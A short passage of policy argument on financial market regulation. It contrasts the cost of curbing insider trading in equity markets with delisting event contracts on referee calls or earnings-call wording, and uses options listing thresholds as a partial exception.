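Macey and Enriques argue that regulators must allow shares and punish misconduct, because eliminating public equity markets to stop insider trading "would destroy capital formation." By contrast, when a registered exchange drops a contract on a referee's next call, it loses some fees and the public loses a forecast it wasn't using.

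Options are a partial exception, because companies don't depend on them to raise money. Exchanges generally list options on a company only if the public holds at least seven million of its shares and it has at least 2,000 shareholders, because wide ownership makes the share price harder to manipulate. The shares of smaller companies still trade without options. Similarly, an exchange could stop listing contracts on the words a chief executive will use in an earnings call, but the share price would still respond to what the chief executive said.
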